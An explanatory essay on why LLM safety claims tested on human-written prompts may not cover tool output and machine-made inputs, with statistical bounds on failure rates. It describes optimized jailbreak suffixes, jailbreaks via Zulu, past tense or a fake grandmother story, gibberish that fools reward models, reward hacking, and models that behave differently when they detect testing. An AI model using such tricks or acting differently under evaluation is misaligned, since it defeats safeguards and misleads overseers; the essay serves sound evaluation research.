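# Safety claims that assume inputs resemble human-written text

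## What inputs safety evidence is drawn from

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Chatbots run on such models, as do agents, which are systems in which a model operates software on a user's behalf. Developers and outside evaluators gather evidence that a model is safe, for example that it refuses to help build a weapon or that it keeps a user's files private. They mostly do this by giving the model inputs and examining the results. A person could have written most of these inputs: chat questions, hostile requests that testers thought up, answers that people ranked, and articles from the web. But the resulting safety claims tend to cover everything the model will receive in use, and a good part of that now comes from programs.

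### Tokens, prediction and safety training

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens. A token can be a short word, part of a longer one, a punctuation mark or a piece of code. A model's vocabulary, the list of all its tokens, typically has 100,000 entries or more. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the model as a function that takes one sequence of tokens and produces another. The input sequence is called the context, and every model has a hard limit on how long the context can be.

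Given n tokens, each a number between 1 and the vocabulary size V, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) write this probability as p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. A program picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This definition doesn't require the input to be language. The model returns probabilities for any string of numbers between 1 and V, up to the length limit, just as it does for a sentence.

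A model's training has two stages, both of which use mainly human-written text or model-written imitations of it. "Human-written text" here means text that a person plausibly wrote for other people or for a model, including hostile requests in ordinary language. In the first stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, largely from the internet. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that the resulting model is a poor assistant. It does not follow instructions, probably because web text contains few pairs of instructions and answers, and it reproduces the bias and toxicity of its sources. The developer therefore trains it further on worked examples of instructions and on human judgements of which answers are better. The part of this second stage that teaches the model to refuse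 harmful requests is its safety training.

Text that resembles human writing is a tiny share of what a model can receive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20 = 10^100 possible sequences of 20 tokens, roughly the length of one sentence. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the general formula, vocabulary size to the power of length, and call the space too vast to search exhaustively. If we assume, for illustration, that a writer could sensibly continue in 100 ways at each position, there are 100^20 = 10^40 plausible sentences, a share of 10^-60. With 1,000 continuations per position, the share is still only 10^-40. The share also falls steeply with length, and at 200 tokens with 100 continuations per position it is 10^-600.

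This arithmetic is not alarming by itself, because almost all of the other sequences are noise that no user or program will ever send. But sampling cannot cover the space, since a million test prompts are a negligible part of 10^100. Anyone who tests only on human-written text has to assume something about the rest, and how much that assumption matters depends on which other sequences reach the model in practice.

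### Three sources of input

People are the familiar source of inputs, and some of them are hostile. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who wants output that the developer prohibits, from a malicious third party, who plants text where an honest user's model will read it, such as in an email. Both can write in ordinary language. A threat, or a pretext meant to talk a model out of a refusal, is still human-written text.

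Inputs can also come from a search, in which a program proposes many candidates, scores them, keeps the best and repeats. The score might be the probability that a model complies with a harmful request. The resulting inputs are optimized inputs, whether or not a person can read them. Because the search looks for cases where a safety claim fails, it can find an input that a random sample of any feasible size would miss. Carlini and colleagues give two reasons to study these inputs. Real attackers may use them, and they reveal a system's worst-case behaviour even where nobody expects an attack, much as an engineer might test a self-driving car under the worst conditions without believing that someone wants it to crash. An evaluator interested only in how often a model fails in daily use may reasonably give the second reason less weight.

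The remaining inputs are machine-generated, meaning that a program or another model produced them without any search against the system under test. Agents receive many of these. An agent's model can request a tool call, such as opening a file or running a command. The surrounding software carries out the request, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. According to *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the new input on each run is usually a user's message or a tool's output.

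Tool output triggers far more model runs than people do, at least in programming. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. User messages triggered an average of 8.9 runs per session, and tool results triggered 73.6. A few very long sessions inflate both averages, but the medians are 1 and 15. The count slightly understates the human share, because a message sent while the agent is busy arrives with the next tool result and counts as a tool-triggered run. The developers were also using the agents for research, so the ratio may not hold for other kinds of work. *Codified Context* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in one software project, with 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 turns that agents took on their own.

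Measured by volume, the human share appears smaller still. In *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, Mason (2026) analysed 857 coding-agent sessions of a single heavy user. Tool results made up 79.4% of the bytes in the conversations, the model's own text 12.7% and the user's text 7.9%. These shares do not show how much of the text machines wrote, because three quarters of the tool output consisted of files that the agent had opened, and people may have written many of those. A tool result can contain a colleague's notes, an automatic log, an attacker's planted instruction or, in principle, an optimized string. Text that appears to come from the user can also be machine-written. In 567 of the 857 sessions, an agent had delegated a subtask, so a model had written what looks like the user's opening request.

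Some tool output has no human author in any sense. In *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined agent sessions from real use and found that tool output took up the largest share of the context. It mixed prose and code with exact values such as file paths, identifiers and checksums (strings that a program computes to verify a file). Changing one character in such a value can make a later action fail. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) proposes a model that compresses tool output into latent tokens, which are lists of numbers that don't correspond to words, so a person could not write such an input or read it to review it.

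### Unreadable text and text without a human author

Text that no person wrote can still be readable, although the best-known optimized inputs are not. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) classify work on fooling the models that score answers. They record whether the researchers obtained an input by hand or by a search, and separately whether a person can read it. Of the seven lines of work they classify, five used readable text, and two of those five found it by a search. Adding software as a third source gives six combinations of source and readability.

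| Source | Readable | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A question typed into a chat window | Gibberish that researchers composed by hand to disrupt an automated judge, in the classification by Zhang and colleagues |
| A search | Fluent answers that an attacking model learned to write because a scoring model overrates them, in the same classification | The optimized suffixes of Zou and colleagues |
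| Software or another model | One agent's written instructions to another | A checksum in a tool's output, as in the sessions of He and colleagues |

A filter that blocks all unreadable text would stop the harmless checksum along with the suffix, but it would let through the fluent answer that a search had found. A human reviewer would also miss the fluent answer, because nothing about it looks odd. Readability also depends on the reader. Duan and colleagues found that models can answer questions from passages that look like noise to people.

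### Where human-written text enters the evidence

In a behavioural evaluation, testers run the model on a fixed set of prompts and count how often it does something it should not. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues observed that almost all methods of measuring harmlessness relied on test cases designed by people.

Red-teaming is more open-ended, because testers try to make the model fail and may change approach as they go. The failures they can find depend on the inputs they think to write. Automation has not always widened the range of inputs. Zhang and colleagues note that an early project in 2022 trained a model to do the attacking, but it still produced prompts in natural language.

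Reward models are a less visible form of evidence. A reward model gives an answer a numerical score, which developers use as the target when they train another model. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt in which a person or an automatic check has marked one as better. Human-written text enters through the prompts and often through the judgements, both in training and when researchers check the scores. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test of reward models, about 70% of the 1,865 prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. Other models wrote most of the answers, but these are readable and of the sort a user would see. The restriction to readable text matters because Zhang and colleagues found gibberish that leading reward models score above good answers.

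Interpretability research studies a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activations into many rarely active features, which researchers then try to describe in words. To collect activations, researchers run human-written passages through the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used five million tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with each entry cut off after 128 tokens. *DLM-Scope* (2026) used the Common Pile, a large collection of openly licensed text. Both choices are sensible for studying how a model handles prose, but a feature description based on encyclopedia articles is weaker evidence about what the same feature does on error logs.

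### The question of 2023 and what followed

The worry that safety results might depend on the kind of input is older than chatbots. By June 2023, researchers had known for about a decade that tiny, carefully computed changes to a picture could make an image classifier give almost any answer. That month, Carlini and colleagues extended the question to language models, asking whether those trained to be helpful and harmless, or "aligned", were also "adversarially aligned", meaning harmless on worst-case inputs.

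Researchers used the best automatic text searches then available to try to make models produce toxic words. The searches succeeded in up to 84% of attempts on GPT-2, an older model without safety training, and in at most 8% on Vicuna, an open model with safety training. To check whether Vicuna was robust or the searches were weak, the researchers built test cases on GPT-2 for which brute force had already found an input that worked. The better search solved 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could alter ten times as many tokens. Because the searches missed most of these cases, their low success rate on Vicuna was poor evidence that it was safe. Optimized images made every tested model that accepts both images and text produce the toxic output, and the researchers conjectured that a better search would do the same with text alone.

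Confirmation came a month later, when Zou and colleagues, a group that included Carlini and Nasr, reported that an improved search could find suffixes, short strings added after a request, that undid refusals. With these suffixes, Vicuna produced 99 of the 100 harmful behaviours on their list. Suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial models that the search had not used, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. All of these models are long out of date, so the percentages don't describe any model on sale now. The result still shows that a model's reliable refusal of a harmful request in plain words doesn't guarantee that it will refuse when meaningless-looking text follows the request. The spread from 84% to 2.1% also shows that a failure in one model need not appear equally in another.

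In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (February 2025) judged that automatic searches for attacks on language models still did worse than skilled human testers, and often fell well short of full success even on undefended models. They took this as a sign that tests based on such searches overestimate robustness. They also noted that in image classification, later evaluations found flaws in most proposed defences, often using methods that already existed when the defence was proposed.

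Developers have stopped relying on refusal training alone. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes a strategy of combining safeguards during training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. A press release for the following year's edition, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, says that many safeguards have improved but current risk management is still fallible. It adds that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each. For those models, a visible difference between test inputs and real ones can change the behaviour the evaluator is trying to measure.

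## Writing a safety claim out with its inputs

"The model does not reveal a user's private files" is a typical safety claim, and it doesn't mention inputs. Since nobody can test every input, readers have to guess which ones the evidence covers. A fuller version would name the inputs, the model's settings, what counts as a failure, and how often failures may happen.

The test distribution, Q, is the source of an evaluation's inputs, such as a published list of hostile requests. The deployment distribution, P, is the mixture of inputs that the system receives in use. The failure rate on either distribution is the share of its inputs on which the model does what the claim says it will not do. Evaluators measure the failure rate on Q, but most readers care about the rate on P, so they need a reason to think that the result carries over. That reason, when stated, is called the linking assumption.

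### Details that change the number

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a model's failure rate also depends on how the testers try to provoke harm, how they score the answers, what attacker they have in mind and how they sample. Changing any of these choices changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

Kaur's example is the published documentation for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. It reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 test prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. So 4 in 328 is a rate per prompt. Users receive one response at a time, and the document didn't give the number of harmful responses, which is needed to calculate a rate per response.

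A safety claim can also depend on the model's temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled replies to one fixed prompt at two temperatures. They saw no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0, so a claim based on the lower temperature would have been misleading for a product that runs at the higher one.

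Even "on this benchmark" can mean two things. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate is less certain because it must account for chance in which questions the benchmark's makers picked. Neither is an estimate for P unless the benchmark's questions resemble what users and programs send.

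### Four types of claim

The claim "the model does not reveal a user's private files" has at least four meanings, depending on which inputs it covers. The numbers in this table are only illustrations.

| Type | The claim written out | Effect of finding one input that makes the model fail |
|---|---|---|
| Average | On this product's traffic, the model reveals a private file on at most 1 in 10,000 inputs | Small, unless such inputs are common in the traffic |
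| Rare-event | Over the next 10 million inputs from that traffic, the chance of even one disclosure is at most 1% | Serious if the input has a fair chance of turning up among the 10 million |
| Worst-case | For every input in a named set, such as a request for the file followed by any 20 tokens, the chance of disclosure is below 1 in 1,000 | Fatal if the input is in the set and the model fails on it at least that often |
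| Mechanism | The model withholds the file because it recognises that the requester lacks permission, however the request is worded | Serious if the lack of permission was clear from the input |

A claim about the average rate of failure suits failures that are fairly common and individually tolerable. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a direct way for OpenAI to support such a claim. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. After release, they compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the observed ones. They also made predictions from prompts selected because they had provoked misbehaviour before. For types of prohibited content whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the replayed conversations correctly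 predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the selected prompts. Both sets came from real use, so the selection of hard cases is the most likely reason the second set was a worse guide to the average.

However, their P was narrower than "ChatGPT in use" because they left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from the coding agent Codex and from other companies' software. The result therefore supports average claims about ordinary chat, but gives much less support to claims about the tool output that makes up most of an agent's input.

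Rare-event claims require a much lower failure rate. A model that fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs satisfies the average claim in the table, but it would reveal about 1,000 files over 10 million inputs. To meet the rare-event claim, it could fail on only about one in a billion inputs. Nobody can run billions of tests for each claim, so researchers extrapolate from smaller sets of tests.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Given n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and one reply to each, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This can be high even when every elicitation probability is tiny. With a million queries at one in a million each, it is 63%. The researchers also measure the worst queries by the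 highest elicitation probability among the n and by the share of queries above a chosen threshold.

To forecast these, Jones and colleagues plot a transformed elicitation probability against the logarithm of the number of queries, fit a straight line to the ten highest values in a small test, and extend it. Forecasts for 90,000 queries from a test of 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. But the method assumes that P and Q are the same, as they acknowledge. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes the same assumption in its test of such forecasts. It used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries and split them at random into an "evaluation" part and a "deployment" part. The forecasts worked well, which is good evidence for extrapolating to more inputs of the same kind but no evidence about new kinds.

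A worst-case claim needs to name the set of inputs it covers, because a claim about "any input" is usually impossible to establish. Even the modest set in the table has roughly 10^100 members, too many to cover by sampling. A search can refute the claim by finding one bad input. If it finds none, it supports the weaker claim that nobody found a bad input within a given search budget (the queries, computing power or hours spent looking).

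Even a single prompt, the smallest possible set of inputs, has too many possible replies to check. Nazeri and colleagues use a guided search to find harmful replies to the prompt and add up their probabilities. The true probability of harm is at least this sum, even if the guidance is poor, but it may be higher because the search may have missed other harmful replies.

A mechanism claim is about why the model behaves as it does. Kaur makes a similar distinction between behavioural safety, refusing particular formulations, and structural safety, a robust tendency to avoid the harm itself. Mechanism claims are attractive because a correct one could serve as the linking assumption. If a model withholds files because it checks permission, and the check works on every kind of input in P, the choice of test prompts matters much less.

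An evaluator who looks inside the model still needs inputs from P. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many samples an evaluator needs when a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, can detect the internal state that leads to failure. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the state is present and when it is absent. By Srivastava's formula, the evaluator can then use about 62,000 deployment inputs and as many test inputs to estimate the failure rate on P to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The probe must also be this accurate on deployment inputs, which is a separate linking assumption.

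### Why a clean result on Q puts no bound on P

Let h(x) be the probability that the model fails on input x. The failure rate on the test distribution Q is the sum of Q(x)h(x) over all inputs, and the failure rate on the deployment distribution P is the sum of P(x)h(x). If the model always fails on inputs in some region A and never fails outside it, these rates are Q(A) and P(A), the shares of test and deployment inputs that fall in A.

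Those shares can differ widely. Suppose A contains 1 in 10,000 test inputs and 90% of deployment inputs. The chance that 520 random test prompts all miss A is (1 − 0.0001)^520, or about 95%, so evaluators would have about a 95% chance of reporting zero failures for a model that fails on 90% of deployment inputs. Kaur gives the general version, in which Q(A) can be arbitrarily close to zero while P(A) is arbitrarily close to one. Finding zero failures on Q therefore can't rule out any failure rate on P unless the evaluators add an assumption that connects Q and P.

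This can happen without an attacker or a deceptive model. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested on data with hardly any snow, then bought by someone who lives where it snows on nearly every trip. For a language model, A might be inputs that contain long tool results, which most lists of chat prompts lack but a coding agent routinely receives.

Better statistical methods cannot solve this problem. Srivastava considers two models that behave identically outside A, one safe everywhere and the other unsafe inside A. With m random test inputs, any method of estimating the failure rate on P has an expected error of at least (P(A) × L / 4) × (1 − Q(A))^m on one of the two models. L is the difference between the unsafe model's failure rates inside and outside A. In the example above, where L is 1, the minimum expected error is 21 percentage points.

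More testing helps only if inputs drawn from Q fall in A often enough. An evaluator needs 2,996 test inputs to have a 95% chance of hitting a region that holds 1 in 1,000 of them, and about 30,000 if the region holds 1 in 10,000. The theorem proves that such models are possible, but not that a given model is one of them. Many evaluators will think it unlikely that failures cluster so neatly where they didn't test, and they may be right, but they should write down their reasons.

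### Limiting how far P can depart from Q

One assumption that repairs the argument limits how much more common any input can be in use than in testing. Write r(x) for the ratio P(x)/Q(x). Since P(x) = r(x)Q(x), the failure rate on P equals the sum of r(x)Q(x)h(x), an identity that *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) also takes as its starting point. If r(x) is at most C for every input, replacing r(x) by C can only increase the sum, so:

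failure rate on P ≤ C × failure rate on Q

If C is 1, the two distributions are identical. If C is 10, a failure rate of at most 0.1% on Q guarantees at most 1% on P.

The derivation uses the same h(x) for both distributions. This assumes what statisticians call covariate shift, in which the frequency of inputs changes but what follows from a given input does not (*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, 2026). For a language model, this assumption holds only if x includes everything the model receives, such as the developer's instructions, earlier messages and tool results, and if the settings match. A mismatch in these can cause larger errors than a change in what users ask. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a misbehaviour they call calculator hacking, but observed 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences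 between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

A finite C is a strong assumption, which *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) calls stringent. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) gives an example: if a quantity follows a normal curve in each of two groups, the ratio between the curves stays within fixed limits in both directions only if the curves are identical. The bound on P needs a limit in only one direction, and a Q with a wider spread than P can provide it. This is a reason to make test inputs more varied than the expected traffic.

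With text, the ratio also grows quickly with length, because the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token in a 200-token passage is 10% more likely in use than in testing, the passage's ratio is 1.1^200, or about 190 million. Calculating C string by string is therefore of little use. It is more practical to group inputs by source and assume that each group's failure rate is the same in testing and in use. C is then the largest value, across groups, of a group's share of inputs in use divided by its share of test inputs. If tool output makes up 2% of test inputs and 40% of inputs in use, C is at least 20.

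A weaker assumption about r(x) gives a weaker bound. *Optimally tackling covariate shift* also considers limiting only the average of r(x)² over Q, which allows a very large ratio on a few inputs. If that average is at most V², then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the failure rate on P is at most V times the square root of the rate on Q. With V = 2 and a rate of 0.57% on Q, the limit is about 15%. An evaluator could instead name a class of distributions that P might belong to and calculate the worst case within it, as in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024). An evaluator could also estimate r(x) from data, but any error in the estimate would carry over into the result. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation* notes that much of the existing theory assumes the ratio is bounded or known exactly.

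None of these methods covers inputs that occur in P but never in Q. For those inputs, Q(x) is zero, so C is infinite, and testing more inputs from Q doesn't help.

### Zero failures in 520 prompts

Suppose a model has no failures on 520 independent prompts drawn from Q. If its true failure rate on Q is u, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − u)^520. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for u gives the 95% upper bound:

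u = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.57%

If the true rate were higher than 0.57%, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the same rule, u = 1 − α^(1/n), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, for small drug trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. They warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. At 95% confidence, 3/n is a good quick estimate of u.

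Suppose that 95% of deployment inputs resemble Q and the other 5% come from an untested source, such as other agents' messages. Without a linking assumption for that source, the model could fail on every input from it. The bound on P is then 0.95 × 0.57% + 5%, or 5.55%, nearly ten times the figure for Q. If the untested share is 1%, the bound is 1.57%.

| Prompts tested with no failures | Nothing untested | 1% of use untested | 5% of use untested |
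|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 1.57% | 5.55% |
| 5,200 | 0.06% | 1.06% | 5.05% |
| 52,000 | 0.006% | 1.01% | 5.01% |

Testing a hundred times as many prompts from Q lowers the bound in the last column only from 5.55% to 5.01%. Testing a few hundred prompts from the missing source would lower it far more, because a measured bound would replace the assumption that the model always fails on prompts from that source.

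These figures assume that the untested share is known and that the prompts are independent, and both assumptions are often doubtful. Many benchmarks contain groups of prompts written from the same template, and a model that handles one prompt in a group probably handles the others. Kaur calculates that if each template has ten prompts and the correlation between their results is 0.1, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 274 independent ones.

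### Whether strange inputs should count

People disagree about whether a model's failures on odd inputs found by search should count against a safety claim, though they agree that a search can find such inputs.

There are two arguments for discounting failures found by search. First, Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice. Second, such failures may reveal little about a model's aims. If someone tries thousands of rewordings of an innocent request, the model may eventually slip on one, which is a real failure but hardly shows that the model intends harm.

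An online essay, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, takes the opposite view. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. The essay covers only blatant cases, such as requests for a nerve agent recipe. Nobody rewarded models for answering these requests, the models apparently know that answering is wrong, and companies have strong reasons to fix the problem. Yet models have answered when the same request was written in Zulu, phrased in the past tense or placed inside a data file. The essay concludes that the models learned narrow cues that produce refusals on the training data, rather than the rule against helping people do serious harm. The argument doesn't depend on gibberish prompts, since most of the examples are unusual but readable.

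A failure on a rare input matters little to an average claim, provided that the input really is rare. A particular string of 20 random tokens will practically never turn up by accident, but people who search for such strings then use them, and may publish them for others to copy. How often the strings appear therefore depends on how often people send them deliberately. Suppose 1 in 100,000 inputs contains such a string and the attack always works. The average failure rate rises by only 0.001 percentage points, which is far too little to make the average claim in the table above false. Over 10 million inputs, however, the same attack reveals about 100 files, so the rare-event claim is false.

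Training against a reward model can also act as a search for answers that the reward model overrates. The trained model's answers are the reward model's deployment inputs, so training can make inputs common that no person would write. The claim that "such inputs hardly occur" is therefore a prediction about what people and training processes will do, and anyone who relies on it should give evidence for it.

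A strange input refutes a worst-case claim only if it belongs to the named set, however rare it is, so the argument should be about which set to name. A system can be defensible even if a bad input exists somewhere. One commenter on the essay compares such an input to a password, which gets past a login screen but is too hard to find. A developer who relies on this defence is claiming that the system is safe against a limited amount of searching, and should state that limit.

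The essay's argument applies most directly to mechanism claims, where a rare failure can be as informative as a common one. Critics reply that a model can be deceived without having bad values. In one old jailbreak, the user claimed that a late grandmother used to sing the recipe for napalm as a lullaby. A model that believed the story may have been applying a sensible rule to false facts. This reply works for sob stories but not for a request in the past tense, which gives the model nothing false to believe. Another commenter argues that a language model can play many characters, and that some jailbreaks replace the well-behaved assistant with a different one. The author answers that users need the whole system to be safe, whichever character is speaking.

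The lapses refute the claim that these models refuse harmful requests whatever their form, but they are weaker evidence about why the models fail to refuse. A model might recognise the harm and answer anyway, as the essay assumes, or the odd form might keep it from recognising the harm. An evaluator can begin to separate these explanations by asking the model, in the same form, whether the request is harmful. If the model classifies a Zulu request as harmful and then answers it, poor comprehension of Zulu does not explain the failure.

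## Checking whether a model responds to text people cannot read

An evaluator who has tested a model only on readable text can gauge how much the untested inputs matter by checking whether unreadable text carries meaning the model can use. If it does, a harmful request could arrive in a form that no test included, and the evaluator needs evidence that the model would refuse it in that form too. If the text only confuses the model, the main risk is a wrong answer, which can still do damage when an agent acts on it. Experiments since 2023 mostly suggest that models can use meaning in such text, though ordinary words left in it explain part of the effect.

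### Evil twins

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) looked for "evil twins", garbled prompts that have the same effect on a model as readable ones. For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", they had Vicuna write 100 replies and then searched for a different prompt that made those replies as probable as possible. The search returned a jumble of word fragments, partly in Cyrillic, ending in "of stars efect".

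They measured how closely a twin p matches the original prompt p\* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log P(d | p\*) − log P(d | p) over replies d to the original prompt. It is zero when the two prompts give every reply the same probability. The star-formation twin scored 4.4. GPT-4 guessed the prompt from the replies, and its readable question, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", scored 16.3. If the logarithms are natural, a typical reply is about 80 times less probable under the twin than under the original, and about 12 million times less probable under GPT-4's question.

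The search improved on GPT-4's guess for 92% of 100 prompts when it started from that guess, but only 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens.

The twins also worked on models that were not used to find them. GPT-4 judged whether each model's reply answered the original prompt, and gave the top rating to 75 of 100 replies from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. A string that only exploited a quirk of Vicuna should not have worked this well on other models.

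*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared human and machine-made prompts for recalling facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. On the larger of the two models tested, the machine-made prompts gave 46.1% correct answers and the human ones 28.8%. That gain is unremarkable by itself, because the search that produced the machine-made prompts optimized for accuracy on this kind of task. But the machine-made prompts had an average perplexity, a per-token measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, of about 30,000, against 400 for the human ones. A model can evidently make good use of text to which it assigns extremely low probability.

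### Rebuilding a sentence from noise

An evil twin only has to produce similar replies. Duan and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that models should be able to recover the original sentence from the unreadable string. For a sentence S, they looked for the string S′ that satisfies:

S′ = the x that maximizes Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(S | x, t)

Here x is a candidate string, M runs over the models in the search, and t runs over instructions such as "translate this into natural language". P_M is the probability that model M answers with exactly the original sentence. The search began with the sentence's words shuffled and exclamation marks scattered among them. It then changed one token at a time and kept the candidate with the highest total score on two small open models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. When the researchers asked for a translation, they got the original back word for word in 56% of cases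 on one dataset and 66% on another.

The researchers then asked seven models plain English questions about the unreadable passages. The first dataset, SynContextQA, has 100 short passages about invented companies and people, so the answers cannot come from a model's training. The second, SimGSM8K, has 100 easy school arithmetic problems. As a control, the researchers used the shuffled text that the search started from. Since this text contains all the original words, the difference between results on the shuffled and searched text shows what the search added.

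| Dataset | Models | Natural | Shuffled | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynContextQA | The two in the search | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| SynContextQA | Five others | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| SimGSM8K | The two in the search | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| SimGSM8K | Five others | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

On the five other models, which included GPT-4o, the search recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost to shuffling on the invented facts, and 44% on the arithmetic. Results varied widely between models. On the invented facts, Llama-3-70B reached 0.93 with searched text, while the smaller Llama-3-8B reached only 0.63. The researchers attribute the weaker arithmetic results partly to longer passages, for which it is harder to find a good string.

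They also trained models on unreadable instructions paired with readable answers. To make the data, they shortened the instructions in LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, and replaced them with unreadable versions found by search. They compared three models trained this way with the same models trained on the readable instructions. A judge model preferred the answers from the models trained on unreadable instructions 49.7% of the time on average, where 50% would mean no difference.

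A model can learn a lot from the answers alone, so a good score after training on unreadable instructions is weaker evidence than it sounds that the model learned from those instructions. On MixEval, a mixture of question-answering tests, Llama-3-8B scored 0.557 after training on readable instructions, 0.547 with unreadable ones and 0.516 with no instructions. Llama-3-70B's corresponding scores of 0.760, 0.748 and 0.631 are more convincing, because the unreadable instructions clearly contributed something that the answers did not.

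### Leftover keywords

Duan and colleagues propose that a model filters out the noise and infers the meaning from the remaining words. To test this, they deleted one token at a time and measured how far the model's final internal state moved. Deleting a token from the original sentence usually had a larger effect than deleting a noise token. They also found that as the model processed the question after an unreadable passage, its internal state moved closer to the one for the readable passage. The question apparently helps the model put the words in order, so the same string may have less effect when nothing follows it.

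The obvious objection is that people can still partly read the strings. One arithmetic problem says that Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. The searched version still contains "Carly", "collected", "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and all three numbers, so a patient person could probably solve it. The researchers concede that results were much worse when they barred the original words from the search.

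The researchers tried to answer the objection by keeping only the most influential 30%, 50% or 70% of each problem's tokens, with or without random tokens mixed in. Accuracy on four models never rose above 0.28, compared with 0.41 to 0.75 for the searched text. This comparison is unfair because shortening a problem can remove information needed to solve it. Their 70% version of the starfish problem, for example, omits the number 14, which is needed to work out the total. The shuffled control is fairer because it drops nothing, and the searched text still scored twice as high as that control on the five other models. So the words alone don't explain the whole effect. The search may have found a more helpful order or added helpful tokens, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these.

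Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined machine-made prompts token by token. Their main analysis covers 208 ten-token prompts for Pythia-6.9B, an open model. In 73% of the prompts, they could delete at least one token without changing the model's continuation. Some of the remaining tokens were fillers, which they could swap for many unrelated tokens. Others were keywords, which tolerated only a few substitutes, usually related ones such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token was almost impossible to replace, and it usually led naturally into the continuation.

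Keywords alone don't seem to explain why gibberish prompts work, because the order of the tokens matters. When the researchers shuffled every token except the last, the continuation's similarity to the original fell to 0.06, on a scale where 1 means identical. Results for readable prompts were similar. On average, 61% of their tokens could be removed, but shuffling the rest lowered the similarity to 0.02. This suggests that gibberish prompts exploit the way models process ordinary prose.

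One earlier result seems to conflict with this. Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a placeholder for unknown text, and found that this usually disturbed the twins more than it disturbed the readable prompts. They concluded that even the odd-looking tokens matter. Rakotonirina and colleagues instead tried 10,000 common tokens in each position and found harmless substitutes for about three quarters of the tokens. The placeholder may be an unusually disruptive substitute.

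### Internal processing

Machine-made prompts can lead a model to the same answer by a different internal route. Kervadec and colleagues compared which units in the models' layers each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type, but only 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. They suggest that models develop a separate pathway for unnatural text as a side effect of training. They tested only two models, both tiny by today's standards, and the overlap between types was higher in the larger one.

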